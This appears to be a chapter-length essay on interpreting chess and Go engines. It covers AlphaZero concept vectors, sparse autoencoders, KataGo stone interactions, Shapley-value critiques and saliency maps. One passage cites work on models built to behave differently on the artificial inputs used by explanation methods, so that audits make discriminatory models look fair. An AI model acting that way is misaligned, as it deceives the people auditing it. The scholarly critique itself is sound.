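A student may also already have the concept even if agreement is low at the start. *Playing Dumb* examines positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to imitate weak players but finds the best move when set to imitate strong ones. Probes could read 172 chess concepts from its activations with an average accuracy of about 96%, which was almost the same at every setting. Retraining only the last layer raised the share of best moves at the weakest setting from 14.4% to 82.8%. Maia-2 had therefore represented the relevant concepts without acting on them.

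An early version of AlphaZero differs because its whole network is less developed. But it too might represent a concept and give that concept too little weight. Teaching would then correct the weight without adding a new concept.

### Checks on known concepts

Schut and colleagues tested their method on concepts that people had already named. They fitted vectors to some labelled examples and counted how often the constraints held for held-out examples. Guessing would succeed half the time if there were only one comparison to get right.

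| Known concepts | How the examples differ | Share of constraints that held at layer 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces, such as a rook or a knight | The piece is on the board, or the researchers have removed it | 0.99 |
| Parts of Stockfish's formula, such as king safety | The position scores in the top 5% for that part, or lower | 0.76 |
| Strategic themes from a set of chess puzzles | The line is AlphaZero's choice, or a weaker one | 0.92 |
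| Openings | The line is AlphaZero's choice, or a weaker one | 1.00 |

For pieces, as few as ten examples were often enough to nearly match the full result. But this is an easy test, since a missing rook changes the input directly. The result for Stockfish's formula averages very different cases. The constraints always held for some versions of king safety, but only 50 to 60% of the time for the imbalance term. That term was also hard to read from the last layers with probes.

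The strategic themes are the most relevant comparison because they involve lines of play. Even for these themes, the researchers fitted each vector to many positions that people had already sorted by theme. The result shows that AlphaZero's activations contain directions for known strategic ideas, but it provides little evidence that a vector fitted to one unlabelled position will represent any idea.

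To test whether a vector affects the choice of a move, Schut and colleagues push the activations in its direction, which they call concept amplification, and let the network choose:

new z = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖ / ‖v‖)v.

The double bars mean a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the original activations that the researchers replace, and β sets the size of the replacement. A β of 0.01 worked best. In the example above, z = (3, 4, 0) has length 5 and v = (1, 0, 0) has length 1. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.01, the new activations are (1.5, 2, 0) + (0.025, 0, 0) = (1.525, 2, 0).

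Amplifying the vector for a strategic theme helped AlphaZero's network solve puzzles on that theme, and the vectors that did best on the examples kept aside helped the most. The formula mainly shrinks the original activations, as the example shows, and this alone could change the move. But it shrinks them equally whatever the vector, so the shrinking can't explain why the better vectors helped more. Amplifying random vectors of the same length would have been a more direct control. The test also covered only known themes, so it doesn't establish that AlphaZero's moves depend on the vectors for its unnamed concepts.

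### Qc1 and the trouble with naming

In one prototype of an unnamed concept, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king on the kingside. Most chess players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, moving the queen back to the first rank so that it can go to c4 and the other pieces can regroup on the queenside.

This gives up the immediate pressure on the king, and the plan is so slow that Black has time to respond. But according to AlphaZero's analysis, White can't break through on the kingside, and regrouping is the only way to keep an advantage. A grandmaster who studied the position for a limited time missed the idea and chose to capture on h5, expecting only equality.

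Schut and colleagues describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warn that such concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them. Chess players have long known that they can move their pieces to the other side of the board. They would need the concept to help them recognize when to do so despite a promising attack, and the label doesn't help with that.

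A second concept is even harder to describe. One of its prototypes is the position in which AlphaZero's bishop provokes the pawn move to h6. In another, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move, preparing to advance a pawn in front of its own king. The researchers write that the concept exploits the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, but that description would fit many good plans. They concede that it may not be immediately clear what the two examples have in common.

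The researchers also tried to describe the new concepts by their relations to known ones. They scored how strongly each concept was present in thousands of positions and drew an arrow from one concept to another if the one helped predict the other. The second new concept was connected with gaining space and with recapturing material.

This narrows down its meaning very little, because the full map has 180,609 arrows, 29% of all possible ones. Chance alone would produce about 5%. The map has 791 concepts, and the average one has arrows to more than 200 others. Before drawing the map, the researchers removed 580 vectors that were almost perfectly correlated with others, so separate vectors don't always stand for separate ideas.

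### New words for machine concepts

If existing words distort a machine's concept, people could coin a new word for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose this for language models in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. Been Kim was also on the team that studied AlphaZero.

A language model represents every word by a list of numbers. Researchers add a new word to the vocabulary and use it in prompts, for example to request a certain kind of answer. Training adjusts only the new word's numbers until the model responds with the intended concept. The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before when the new word doesn't occur. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), the training examples are pairs of answers to the same request, one that shows the concept and one that doesn't.

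One can then ask the model what the new word means. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) recounts a case in which researchers had trained a word to produce single-sentence answers. The model gave "lack" as a synonym. This makes little sense to a person, but adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions did make the answers much shorter. The synonym was therefore accurate about the model's behaviour but useless to people as a definition.

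AlphaZero and Leela take board positions as input, not words, so this method cannot work on them directly. One could try it on a language model that plays chess well, using prototypes as the examples. But the training pairs must already separate cases of the concept from other cases, which is the hard part in chess. Training would also teach the word only to the model, and a person would still have to learn it from examples. Schut and colleagues avoided the need for new words by showing the grandmasters only prototypes.

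### Sparse autoencoders

Another way to look for unnamed concepts is to break up the activations themselves, without using the search. A network may represent more concepts than it has activations, by giving each concept a direction that overlaps with others. A single activation then responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to separate them. It approximates the activations z in every position as

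z ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where b is a constant and d₁ to dₘ are fixed directions, usually many more than there are activations. The numbers f₁ to fₘ, called features, depend on the position. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalises large features, so that most of them are zero in any one position. People then look at the positions where a feature is largest and try to work out what it responds to.

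In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how well sparse autoencoders recover things that a network is known to represent. They trained more than 500 autoencoders on a small language model that had learned chess from lists of moves, and as many on one that had learned Othello. For each simple fact, such as a knight standing on f3, they looked for the feature that matched it best. They scored the match from 0 to 1, with a high score only if the feature responds to most positions with the knight on f3 and to few others.

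| | Best match with a single feature, chess | Best match with a single feature, Othello | Whole board rebuilt from features, chess | Whole board rebuilt from features, Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Sparse autoencoder, trained model | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A feature that is usually right when it responds can still score about 0.48, the chess result, if it misses many cases. Suppose that 270 positions have a knight on f3, and a feature responds to 90 of them and to 10 other positions. Of its responses, 90% are correct, but it finds only a third of the cases, so its score is 0.49. Other features may cover the remaining cases, so the chess score doesn't mean that the features miss half of the facts. Shared coverage would explain why all the features together rebuild the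 board much better than the single matches suggest.

This complicates the search for new ideas, because a feature without an obvious name may be just a fragment of a familiar concept. The scores also don't measure whether the autoencoders find anything new. As Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, the list of facts comes from the researchers, so a feature for an idea not on the list doesn't raise the score.

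Poupart (2024) combined the two approaches in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*. He trained a sparse autoencoder on Leela's network, using positions from preferred and weaker lines, and reserved some features for the differences between them. A simple classifier that used these features to tell which kind of line a position came from scored 0.57 on the same scale of 0 to 1. Features reserved for what the lines had in common did almost as well, at 0.54. The examples Poupart chose to discuss, such as threats by a rook, are familiar to chess players. It is evidently much harder to tell preferred lines from weaker ones with a single set of features for all positions than to fit a separate vector to each position.

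Studies from 2026 produced clearer features. Lin and colleagues extracted components from a Leela network and asked three chess players to rate, from 1 to 5, how consistently each component responded to the same thing. The average was 4.15 for one type of component and 3.73 for another, compared with 2.05 for the network's original units. The players also rated the complexity of what the components responded to, and the two types averaged only 2.25 and 2.54.

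Some components affect the choice of move as their descriptions predict. One marks squares that an enemy rook defends along a rank. In the position where Leela's network underrates an immediate checkmate, the queen gives mate on h7, which the rook doesn't defend. When Lin and colleagues copied the component's activity to h7, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%.

The descriptions of more complex components usually covered only part of what the network was doing. One component responds to threats of checkmate by the opponent's queen. The rule that Lin and colleagues wrote for it was correct in 67% of the cases where the component was active, but the component was active in only 10% of the cases that fitted the rule. The component probably responds to a narrower kind of threat that nobody has described yet. New knowledge may be more likely to come from such finer distinctions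 within known concepts than from ideas unlike anything people know.

Lin and colleagues argue that their method can find components that match no predefined human concept. However, the components they explain are familiar, and they could not interpret some others. An uninterpretable component might be a new idea or the result of errors in the approximation.

Monroe and colleagues broke up the computation of Maia-3 into 8,192 features and described the first 20 in each layer. The order is arbitrary, so this avoids picking only the clearest ones. Many respond to standard tactics such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. Some made no sense until the researchers looked at which squares they were active on. Maia-3 imitates people, so an unfamiliar pattern in it is probably something people already do but haven't named. But Leela now has a network of the same design that learned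 from self-play games. Features that appear in that network and not in Maia-3 would be good candidates for concepts found only in machines. Monroe and colleagues call their analysis preliminary.

There seems to be no comparable study of a Go network. Zhou and colleagues studied KataGo differently, by breaking down its output into the effects of particular sets of stones.

### What a single direction can miss

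The features from Leela and Maia-3 can respond to the same pattern on any square, which gives them an advantage over the vectors of Schut and colleagues. Layer 19 of AlphaZero's network has 256 activations for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in total, so a vector with few non-zero entries picks out particular squares. An idea that can occur anywhere on the board would therefore need a different vector for each place.

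Requiring few non-zero entries may also exclude the most interesting concepts, since it favours those that depend on a few activations. In Leela's network, the players found that individual units responded inconsistently. If AlphaZero's activations are similar, a meaningful direction may involve many of them. One could look for the sparsest combination of features instead of activations.

Some ideas may not fit a single direction. Suppose an activation is 1 when a player's pieces are concentrated on the kingside and −1 when they are on the queenside. A vector that gives a higher score to regrouping on the queenside, as in the Qc1 position, must then give a lower score to regrouping on the kingside, even though a player would call both switching sides. Unless the network has another activation that responds to switching in general, the method will find at most half of the idea.

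The constraints also require the preferred line to score at least as high as the weaker ones at every step. This suits a plan that brings steady improvement but not one that begins with a concession, unless some direction in the activations already reflects the later benefit. If a good plan rests on two ideas, the method may return a single vector that mixes them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a plan may involve several concepts and that some concepts may be nonlinear.

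The researchers also accept that some of their vectors apply to only one position. Such a vector only records AlphaZero's choice there, since it doesn't help anyone choose a move in other positions. There is better evidence that the vectors that passed the filter are concepts, because students could use their prototypes to find moves in positions they had not seen. But only 2.4% of the candidates passed, and some of those may have passed by luck. One could estimate how many by randomly swapping the preferred and weaker lines, fitting new vectors to these meaningless pairs, and applying the same filter. If nearly as many of the new vectors passed, most of the original ones that passed would have done so by luck.

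## Explaining a Go position by the combined effects of stones

Researchers need a network's activations to compute concept vectors or train sparse autoencoders. They can also study a network without its activations, by removing stones from the board and measuring how the output changes. Zhou and colleagues, from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, did this with KataGo's value network in 2023, hoping to find shapes that Go players could learn. Changing one or two stones can reverse the result of a game, so they wanted an explanation with proven mathematical properties, not just a plausible one.

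### Measuring what stones do together

The value network estimates the probability p that White will win. Zhou and colleagues convert this into an advantage score:

v = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The score is 0 when both players are equally likely to win, 1.5 when White has about an 82% chance, and −1.5 when White has about an 18% chance.

The researchers number the stones they want to explain. They write v(T) for the score of a board that keeps only the numbered stones in the set T. The Harsanyi interaction of a set S is the effect its stones have together, beyond the effects of all the smaller sets within it. The economist John Harsanyi introduced the idea in 1963 for people who bargain in groups. The formula is

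I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over every set T contained in S,

where |S| is the number of stones in S. The full set counts positively, the sets with one stone fewer count negatively, those with two fewer count positively again, and so on. For two stones, this gives v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅), where ∅ means that none of the numbered stones is on the board. The result is zero if the separate effects of the two stones simply add up.

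Here is an invented example with three stones:

| Numbered stones on the board | Score v | Interaction I |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The last interaction, among all three stones, is 1.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 − 0 = 1.2. No pair of stones has an effect beyond the separate effects of its two stones, but all three together raise White's chances to 82%. A Go player might see the three stones as a shape that works only when it is complete.

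This is an AND interaction, because the effect disappears if any one of the stones is missing. In Go, one stone can often do another's job. Suppose that either of two white stones is enough to save a group, so that the score is 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. The formula gives 1 for each stone and −1 for the pair, three numbers for one simple fact. Zhou and colleagues therefore add OR interactions, whose effect appears as soon as any stone in the set is on the board:

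I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(N∖T), again summed over every T contained in S.

N∖T is the board with all the numbered stones except those in T. In the example, the OR interaction of the pair is 1 and the other OR interactions are 0.

To use both kinds of interaction at once, the researchers split the score of every board into two parts and compute the AND interactions from one and the OR interactions from the other. The network does not determine this split, so they use a computer to search for the one that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of all interactions. For the two white stones, AND interactions alone give a sum of 3 and a single OR interaction gives a sum of 1, so the search selects OR.

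### Giving a group of stones its share

A Go position can have hundreds of interactions, which is too many for a player to study. Zhou and colleagues therefore look for coalitions, groups of stones that occur together in many interactions, and calculate how much each coalition contributes to the score. The method comes from the same group: Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, extend the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result among the participants. The Shapley value of a stone is an equal share of every interaction it belongs to. A coalition T gets a share of every interaction that contains all of its stones, in proportion to its size:

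φ(T) = Σ (|T| / |S|) × (I_and(S) + I_or(S)), summed over every set S that contains T.

In the three-stone example, with AND interactions only, the value of coalition {1,2} is 2/2 × 0 + 2/3 × 1.2 = 0.8. The Shapley values of stones 1 and 2 are 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to 1.1. The difference of 0.3 is what the two stones contribute separately, which the coalition formula leaves out. Zheng and colleagues accept such discrepancies as unavoidable, because a network doesn't always treat a group of stones as a unit.

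### From KataGo's games to fifty coalitions

The study of KataGo worked as follows:

1. The researchers let KataGo play against itself to produce a position. They chose five white and five black stones to explain and left all the others on the board.
2. They removed the ten stones in every possible combination, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 boards, and recorded the value network's score for each.
3. They fitted AND and OR interactions to the scores. The fit could also change each score by up to 0.38, to allow for noise.
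4. They kept the interactions that were more than 15% as strong as the strongest one.
5. With guidance from professional players, they marked 50 coalitions and calculated their attributions.

Ten stones are a small part of most positions, but each additional stone doubles the number of boards to evaluate, so explaining 40 stones this way would take about a trillion evaluations.

At first, most of the interactions involved many stones. Zhou and colleagues considered these too specific to one position to be useful to a player. In one illustration, three interactions of three stones each also occurred on a second board, but an interaction of eight stones did not.

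The researchers traced the problem to lopsided boards. When one side has many more stones than the other, the score levels off, and the formula turns this levelling off into interactions. Suppose any one of three white stones is enough to raise the score from 0 to its maximum of 3. Each single stone then has an interaction of 3, each pair −3 and all three together 3, although the stones form no particular shape. The researchers therefore subtracted from each score a correction that depends only on how many more white than black stones remain among the ten. The correction starts as the average score for that difference, and the fit then adjusts it. They could also penalise interactions of six or more stones more heavily.

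Before the correction, 80% to 85% of the interactions were negligible. With it, more than 90% were small across 50 game positions, usually leaving 100 to 250 interactions per board.

### What the players made of the coalitions

Some of the results matched the players' judgment. In one position, coalition {1,5,8} had a higher attribution than {1,2,8}, and the players agreed that white stone 5, which protected four other white stones, was worth more than stone 2. In another position, adding a white stone to a coalition lowered the attribution, and the players thought this stone wasted a move.

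Other results puzzled them. Coalition {1,2,3,4} had an attribution of 1.34 in White's favour, while {1,2,3,9}, which differs by one stone, had 1.71 in Black's favour. Taken at face value, the first makes White's odds of winning nearly four times as high, and the second cuts them to less than a fifth. In another position, the researchers concluded from the attributions that a black stone was a low-value move, but the players considered it valuable.

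The conclusions about wasted moves don't follow from the attributions. Suppose that every stone adds 1 to the score, whatever else is on the board. Each single stone then has an interaction of 1, and all interactions among two or more stones are 0. Coalition {1} gets 1, but {1,2} gets 0, because no nonzero interaction contains both stones. Adding stone 2 lowers the attribution even though the stone is worth as much as any other. One can measure how much a stone contributes to the network's score for a position by removing the stone and comparing the two scores.

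The players' agreement is also weak evidence because they co-wrote the paper. Zhou and colleagues count the matching cases as a fit with human understanding and the conflicting ones as new insights into Go, so no answer from the players could have counted against the method. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case from a company's data science team. Managers accepted a model as useful because some of the features it weighted highly matched their intuitions. When other features did not match, a data scientist reminded the managers that such models use "a lot of complex math".

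### What is proved and what is observed

The main mathematical guarantee is that the network's score for any board equals the sum of all AND interactions whose stones are all present, all OR interactions with at least one stone present, and the score of the board with none of the ten stones. In the three-stone example, the score for stones 1 and 2 is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.3.

This holds for every function, including a table of random numbers. Without the OR interactions, the formula is a Möbius transform, which here turns 1,024 scores into 1,024 interactions from which one can recalculate the scores. An exact sum is therefore no evidence that KataGo uses shapes to evaluate positions.

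Zhou and colleagues also found that their interactions reproduced KataGo's scores well on all the boards. But their published formula for this check adds up all the interactions, including the weak ones, so the theorem largely guarantees the result. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues report errors of less than a millionth when they rebuild network outputs from coalition attributions and the remaining interactions, which confirms that the arithmetic is right.

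The only real finding about KataGo is sparsity, meaning that a few interactions are strong and most are close to zero. If 100 to 250 interactions can replace 1,024 scores, the network's output has a simpler structure than it could have had. But the fitting procedure favors sparse solutions, so some sparsity would appear regardless of the network's structure.

Ten stones form 1,023 non-empty sets, so the fit can use 2,046 AND and OR interactions to reproduce 1,023 differences in score from the board without the ten stones. When a fit like this minimizes the sum of absolute values, there is always a best solution with no more non-zero terms than equations. At least half of the interactions can therefore be zero even if the scores are random.

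More than 90% is well above half, so the result probably reflects something about KataGo, but several choices raise the figure. The 15% threshold is relative, so one very strong interaction can make all the others count as weak. The correction for lopsided boards and the allowance for noise both give the fit more freedom. A change of 0.38 can turn an even position into one where White has a 59% chance of winning.

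The allowance may also affect individual results. An interaction of three stones combines eight scores, and changes of 0.38 in each could add up to about 3. The puzzling attributions were between 1 and 2, so a different allowance might change some of their signs. Zhou and colleagues needed the allowance because the formula magnifies irregularities. They set it at one hundredth of the average strength of the top 1% of interactions before the fit, so these interactions averaged about 38. A score of 38 would mean odds of more than 10^16 to 1 that White wins, so enormous interactions must have been cancelling each other out.

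A simple control would be to shuffle the 1,024 scores among the boards and repeat the fit. Another would be to fit the scores of an untrained network, as in the studies with probes. If either produced nearly as many weak interactions, the 90% figure would be weak evidence of what KataGo has learned.

There is better evidence that the method can recover real structure. Zheng and colleagues trained networks on 20 artificial functions with known interactions and calculated what share of a group's total effect came from interactions containing the whole group. In the three-stone example, the share for {1,2} is 0.8 / 1.1, or about 0.73. In the tests on artificial functions, the share averaged 0.948 for groups that always acted as a unit in the function and 0.013 for groups that never did.

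Researchers outside the group have also found sparsity. *Learning to Understand* (2024) reports that a small number of interactions, each involving few variables, were enough to reproduce three real-world functions almost perfectly. It notes that the remaining interactions may be small rather than exactly zero.

### Does the theory of sparsity apply to Go?

The group also has a proof that interactions must be sparse under certain conditions. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, assume the following:

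1. Interactions of more than M variables have no effect.
2. On average, the network's score rises as more of the input becomes visible.
3. The score doesn't fall too steeply when parts of the input are hidden. For example, a network might keep at least half of its score, on average, when half of the variables are visible.

They derived an upper limit on the number of strong interactions from these conditions. They tested three language models on 1,000 sentences, using ten words from each. Between 85% and 90% of the sentences met the second condition. On average, the models had 29 to 51 strong interactions out of a possible 1,024, while the theoretical limit averaged 184 to 293. The interactions were also fairly sparse in sentences that violated that condition, so the theory doesn't fully explain the sparsity.

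The second condition is less natural in Go than in image recognition, where a network should become more confident that a picture shows a dog as more of the picture is revealed. White's advantage need not grow as stones of both colours return to the board, and it should shrink if Black is winning. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to check strictly whether KataGo's network meets the conditions, so they measured the sparsity directly.

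Ren and colleagues also describe cases in which interactions are not sparse, including tasks that depend on all of the input, such as deciding whether a row of digits contains an odd number of ones. Some Go fights may come close to this. In a race to capture, a single extra empty point next to either group can decide who wins, so nearly every stone around the two groups matters.

### Boards that no game would produce

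The group justifies the third condition by pointing out that networks often have to recognise partly hidden objects. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024), *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) repeat this argument. But nothing on a Go board is hidden. If somebody removes a stone, nothing in KataGo's input marks it as missing, so KataGo evaluates a different position with an empty point there.

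Many of these positions would rarely occur in a game. Players take turns, so they place nearly equal numbers of stones, but 352 of the 1,024 boards change the balance between White and Black by two stones or more. Removing a stone also doesn't undo the effects it had earlier in the game. If it helped to capture other stones, for example, those stones don't come back. KataGo can play handicap games, so it may be able to handle extra stones for one side, but handicap stones go on the board before play begins.

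According to Zhou and colleagues, the score levels off because most of KataGo's training positions have similar numbers of white and black stones. Their correction depends only on the difference between these numbers, so it can't fix an error that KataGo makes about one particular arrangement of stones.

Kumar and colleagues raise the same objection to a family of methods that replace some features of an input and keep the rest. The model then has to evaluate combinations it was not trained on, and its outputs for them affect the explanation of an ordinary case. They cite other researchers who exploited this by building models that discriminated illegally on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so the explanations made the models look fair.

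The interactions can still accurately describe what the value network computes on the 1,024 boards, but they may not show what it relies on in real games. One could check by having KataGo search deeply from each board and comparing the result with the value network's first estimate. If the first estimate was often far off on the stranger boards, interactions that depend on those boards would be poor material for teaching.

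### The choice of stones, and the trouble with single scores

The result also depends on which stones the researchers choose to number. If stone 3 in the three-stone example stays on the board as part of the background, the interaction of stones 1 and 2 is 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.2 instead of 0, and the attribution of coalition {1,2} is 1.2 instead of 0.8. The position and the network are the same. Kumar and colleagues prove a similar point about Shapley values. Adding a variable that duplicates another can change the scores of all the variables, even though the model's predictions stay the same.

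A player who reads that a pair of stones is worth 0.8 can't tell whether the whole effect depends on a third stone. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in a function of three inputs that gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The inputs matter only together. Some methods give every pair a score of zero and miss the effect, while others spread it over the pairs, as if each pair had an effect of its own. Aghilar and colleagues stress that their proof covers this type of function and is not a general impossibility result. The full list of Harsanyi interactions avoids the problem because it keeps the effect of all three inputs as a separate entry, but the coalition attributions reintroduce it.

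Other critics object to the Shapley value itself. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presents cases in which an irrelevant feature gets more credit for a prediction than a relevant one, and cases in which a relevant feature gets none. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. Here a feature counts as relevant if it appears in at least one rule that guarantees the prediction and has no unnecessary parts. Someone who defines relevance differently might reject some of the examples. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that one cause is that the calculation includes sets of features that should not count. In Go, boards that make no sense as positions would be obvious candidates for exclusion.

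*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that people who use such scores to predict how a model would respond to a changed input may do no better than guessing, unless they can make strong additional assumptions. The result applies to common scoring methods, including a popular one based on Shapley values. This matters to a Go player who wants to know whether a shape still works when one stone is moved one point to the left. The player can't learn this even from the complete list of interactions, because the list covers only the effects of removing stones, not moving them.

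### Whether the patterns are true or useful

Interactions can describe KataGo's value network accurately and still pass on its mistakes, such as those about circular groups. The study also leaves out the policy network and the tree search, so a coalition can help explain why KataGo rates a position highly but not why it chooses a move. Zhou and colleagues did not compare the puzzling coalitions with a deeper search or another engine, which might have shown whether the network or the players were right.

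They also did not teach the shapes to anyone and test the result. Zheng and colleagues went a little further when they applied the method to KataGo again. Professional players selected ten stones from positions 40 moves into a game. The researchers also took candidate coalitions directly from the strongest interactions, so that human ideas about shape would not limit the search. Five hired expert players then examined more boards, and on their advice the researchers excluded coalitions of more than six stones as probable noise.

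Some of the remaining coalitions did not fit the players' intuition. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people judge shapes by looking a few moves ahead, while the network has learned long-term regularities from many more games. Noise in the fit or errors on unnatural boards could also produce puzzling coalitions. The players "say they have learned some new knowledge" from the patterns, but the paper doesn't report whether they then chose better moves or judged new positions more accurately.

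The group's later defence of its method rests mainly on sparsity and on how well interactions reproduce a network's output. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) checks that a few strong interactions can approximate the output on all masked versions of an input. This is stricter than adding up every interaction and answers the complaint that the exact sum is trivial, but it doesn't address whether the masked inputs are reasonable. Ren and colleagues are also more cautious than the study of KataGo. They write that it is "hard to say that the interaction is the ultimate explanation" of a network, and they include learning from a network's detailed decision-making among the problems they have yet to solve.

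By 2026 the group was applying the theory to the training of language models. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (October 2026) also uses interactions between stones, but to measure how much tension a position contains. These interactions are relations between stones on the board, so they can't be used to confirm or refute the shapes that Zhou and colleagues extracted from KataGo's network.

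## Telling a tested explanation from a plausible story

Most explanations of a machine's moves come from strong players who study its games but don't measure anything inside the network. They see a surprising move that works and look for a reason in existing chess theory. Players can find a reason there for almost any good move, so finding one is weak evidence that the machine chose the move for that reason.

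*Game Changer* (Sadler and Regan, 2019) gives the best-known explanations of this kind. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster, and Natasha Regan had access to AlphaZero's developers. They studied more than two thousand unpublished games, according to Simon & Schuster's publicity text for the book. They often compare AlphaZero's play with older human games, such as one from 2007 in which Magnus Carlsen, later world champion, attacks with the pawn on the edge of the board.

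In one game, AlphaZero, playing Black, gives up a pawn on a3 that Sadler considered one of Black's strongest assets. He had expected it to exchange a bishop for a knight, and writes that its strategy "took me completely by surprise". He then explains that AlphaZero traded the pawn for activity: White's knight goes to the edge of the board to capture it, and Black's other pawns shut in White's king. His explanation may well be right, and AlphaZero won, but if it had kept the pawn and won, a commentator could have explained just as easily that a far-advanced pawn is valuable in the endgame.

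Sadler and Regan call the workings of AlphaZero's value network "a bit of a mystery" and present their ideas about its style as hypotheses, which they try to check against its games with Stockfish. One hypothesis is that AlphaZero's search leads it towards positions that are promising in many ways, because it averages over all the lines it has examined, while Stockfish values a position by the single best line it has found. If so, part of AlphaZero's style comes from its search rather than from special knowledge in the network. One could test this by giving Leela's network a search that uses only the best line and checking whether it makes fewer long-term sacrifices.

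They also thought AlphaZero judged unequal sets of pieces differently from Stockfish, and evidence from inside the network gives this some support. *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, an article on Chess.com, reports that the network's activations matched Stockfish 8's evaluation of material more and more closely during training, then less closely. The later decline fits their interpretation, although Stockfish's evaluation may only have become harder for a probe to detect in the network.

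### A prediction that game records could contradict

AlphaZero often pushes the pawn on the edge of the board until it stands close to the enemy king. Sadler and Regan devote a chapter to this advance, which they call the march of the rook's pawn. ChessBase's *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)* gives the usual reason, that the pawn cramps the opponent's kingside. Sadler's *A model Grunfeld for White* describes the advance as a "low-cost opening salvo" in a possible attack.

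Such explanations can fit almost any result. In *When Magnus met AlphaZero*, Peter Heine Nielsen (2019), who heads Carlsen's analytical team, discusses a game in which Carlsen's pawn reached h6. He calls Black's position strategically lost, then adds in brackets that Black escaped with a draw. He also notes that AlphaZero often plays the Berlin Defence, a very solid opening, despite its reputation for aggression. He concludes that it will do whatever is required, whether that means sacrificing pieces or being "incredibly solid". That conclusion fits every game AlphaZero could play, so it doesn't help predict any of them.

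Nielsen does make a prediction about another of Carlsen's games from 2019. He thinks AlphaZero would probably have pushed the pawn to h3, whereas the human player built up pressure behind it. Anyone can give that position to Leela, AlphaZero's open-source relative, and see whether it chooses the same move.

The whole theme can also be turned into a prediction. If AlphaZero pushes the pawn to restrict the enemy king, its rook's pawns should reach the fifth rank or beyond more often on the side where that king stands than on the other. Equal rates would contradict the explanation. If Stockfish's pawns show the same difference in the same games, AlphaZero is only doing what other strong engines do.

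Sadler and Regan found that AlphaZero tends to keep more free squares around its king than traditional engines do. Nielsen points out that this must happen late in the game, because AlphaZero usually wins and a checkmated king has no free squares, but he adds that the difference also appears in the opening. A count of pawn moves should therefore stop before either side is clearly winning. It should also compare games in which AlphaZero's king stands on the same side, because pushing the pawn in front of one's own king is risky, and it should exclude the games that suggested the theme.

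The same records could help show whether AlphaZero pushes the pawn to cramp the king or to attack it. A direct attack usually needs the queen, so if the purpose is attack, AlphaZero should push the pawn less often once the queens are off the board. Nielsen mentions an AlphaZero win in which the pawn cramped Black's king with no queens on the board, but one game can't settle the question. Even a complete count would only describe what the network and the search do together.

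### Heat maps and the claims drawn from them

Saliency maps are heat maps that colour the parts of the input that most affect a network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers use these maps to explain game-playing programs. They reviewed 90 papers and found 46 such claims in 11 of them. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the program was focusing on, and 40 also tried to explain its behaviour. Only three claims came with any further test. One of the 46 was that a program had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to say what observation could refute that.

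Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own, based on heat maps of programs they had trained on Atari video games. They used versions of the games in which they could move objects and change the score.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A popular claim is that programs learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. The tunnel was bright, but when the researchers shifted the wall sideways with the tunnel intact, the brightness faded in one direction and grew in the other. Moving the ball and paddle along with the wall didn't restore the original pattern. The brightness therefore depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

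In the maps for Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure, which suggested that the program used the score to guide its route. The researchers froze the score, reset it, made it random or had it count down. The program's results got worse by differing amounts, often because it died early, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. The program evidently used the score in some way, but the maps did not show when the altered score was harming its play.

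The third claim was that enemies became brighter as they approached the player, which would mean that the program had learned to watch for them. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relation between brightness and distance, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their brightness.

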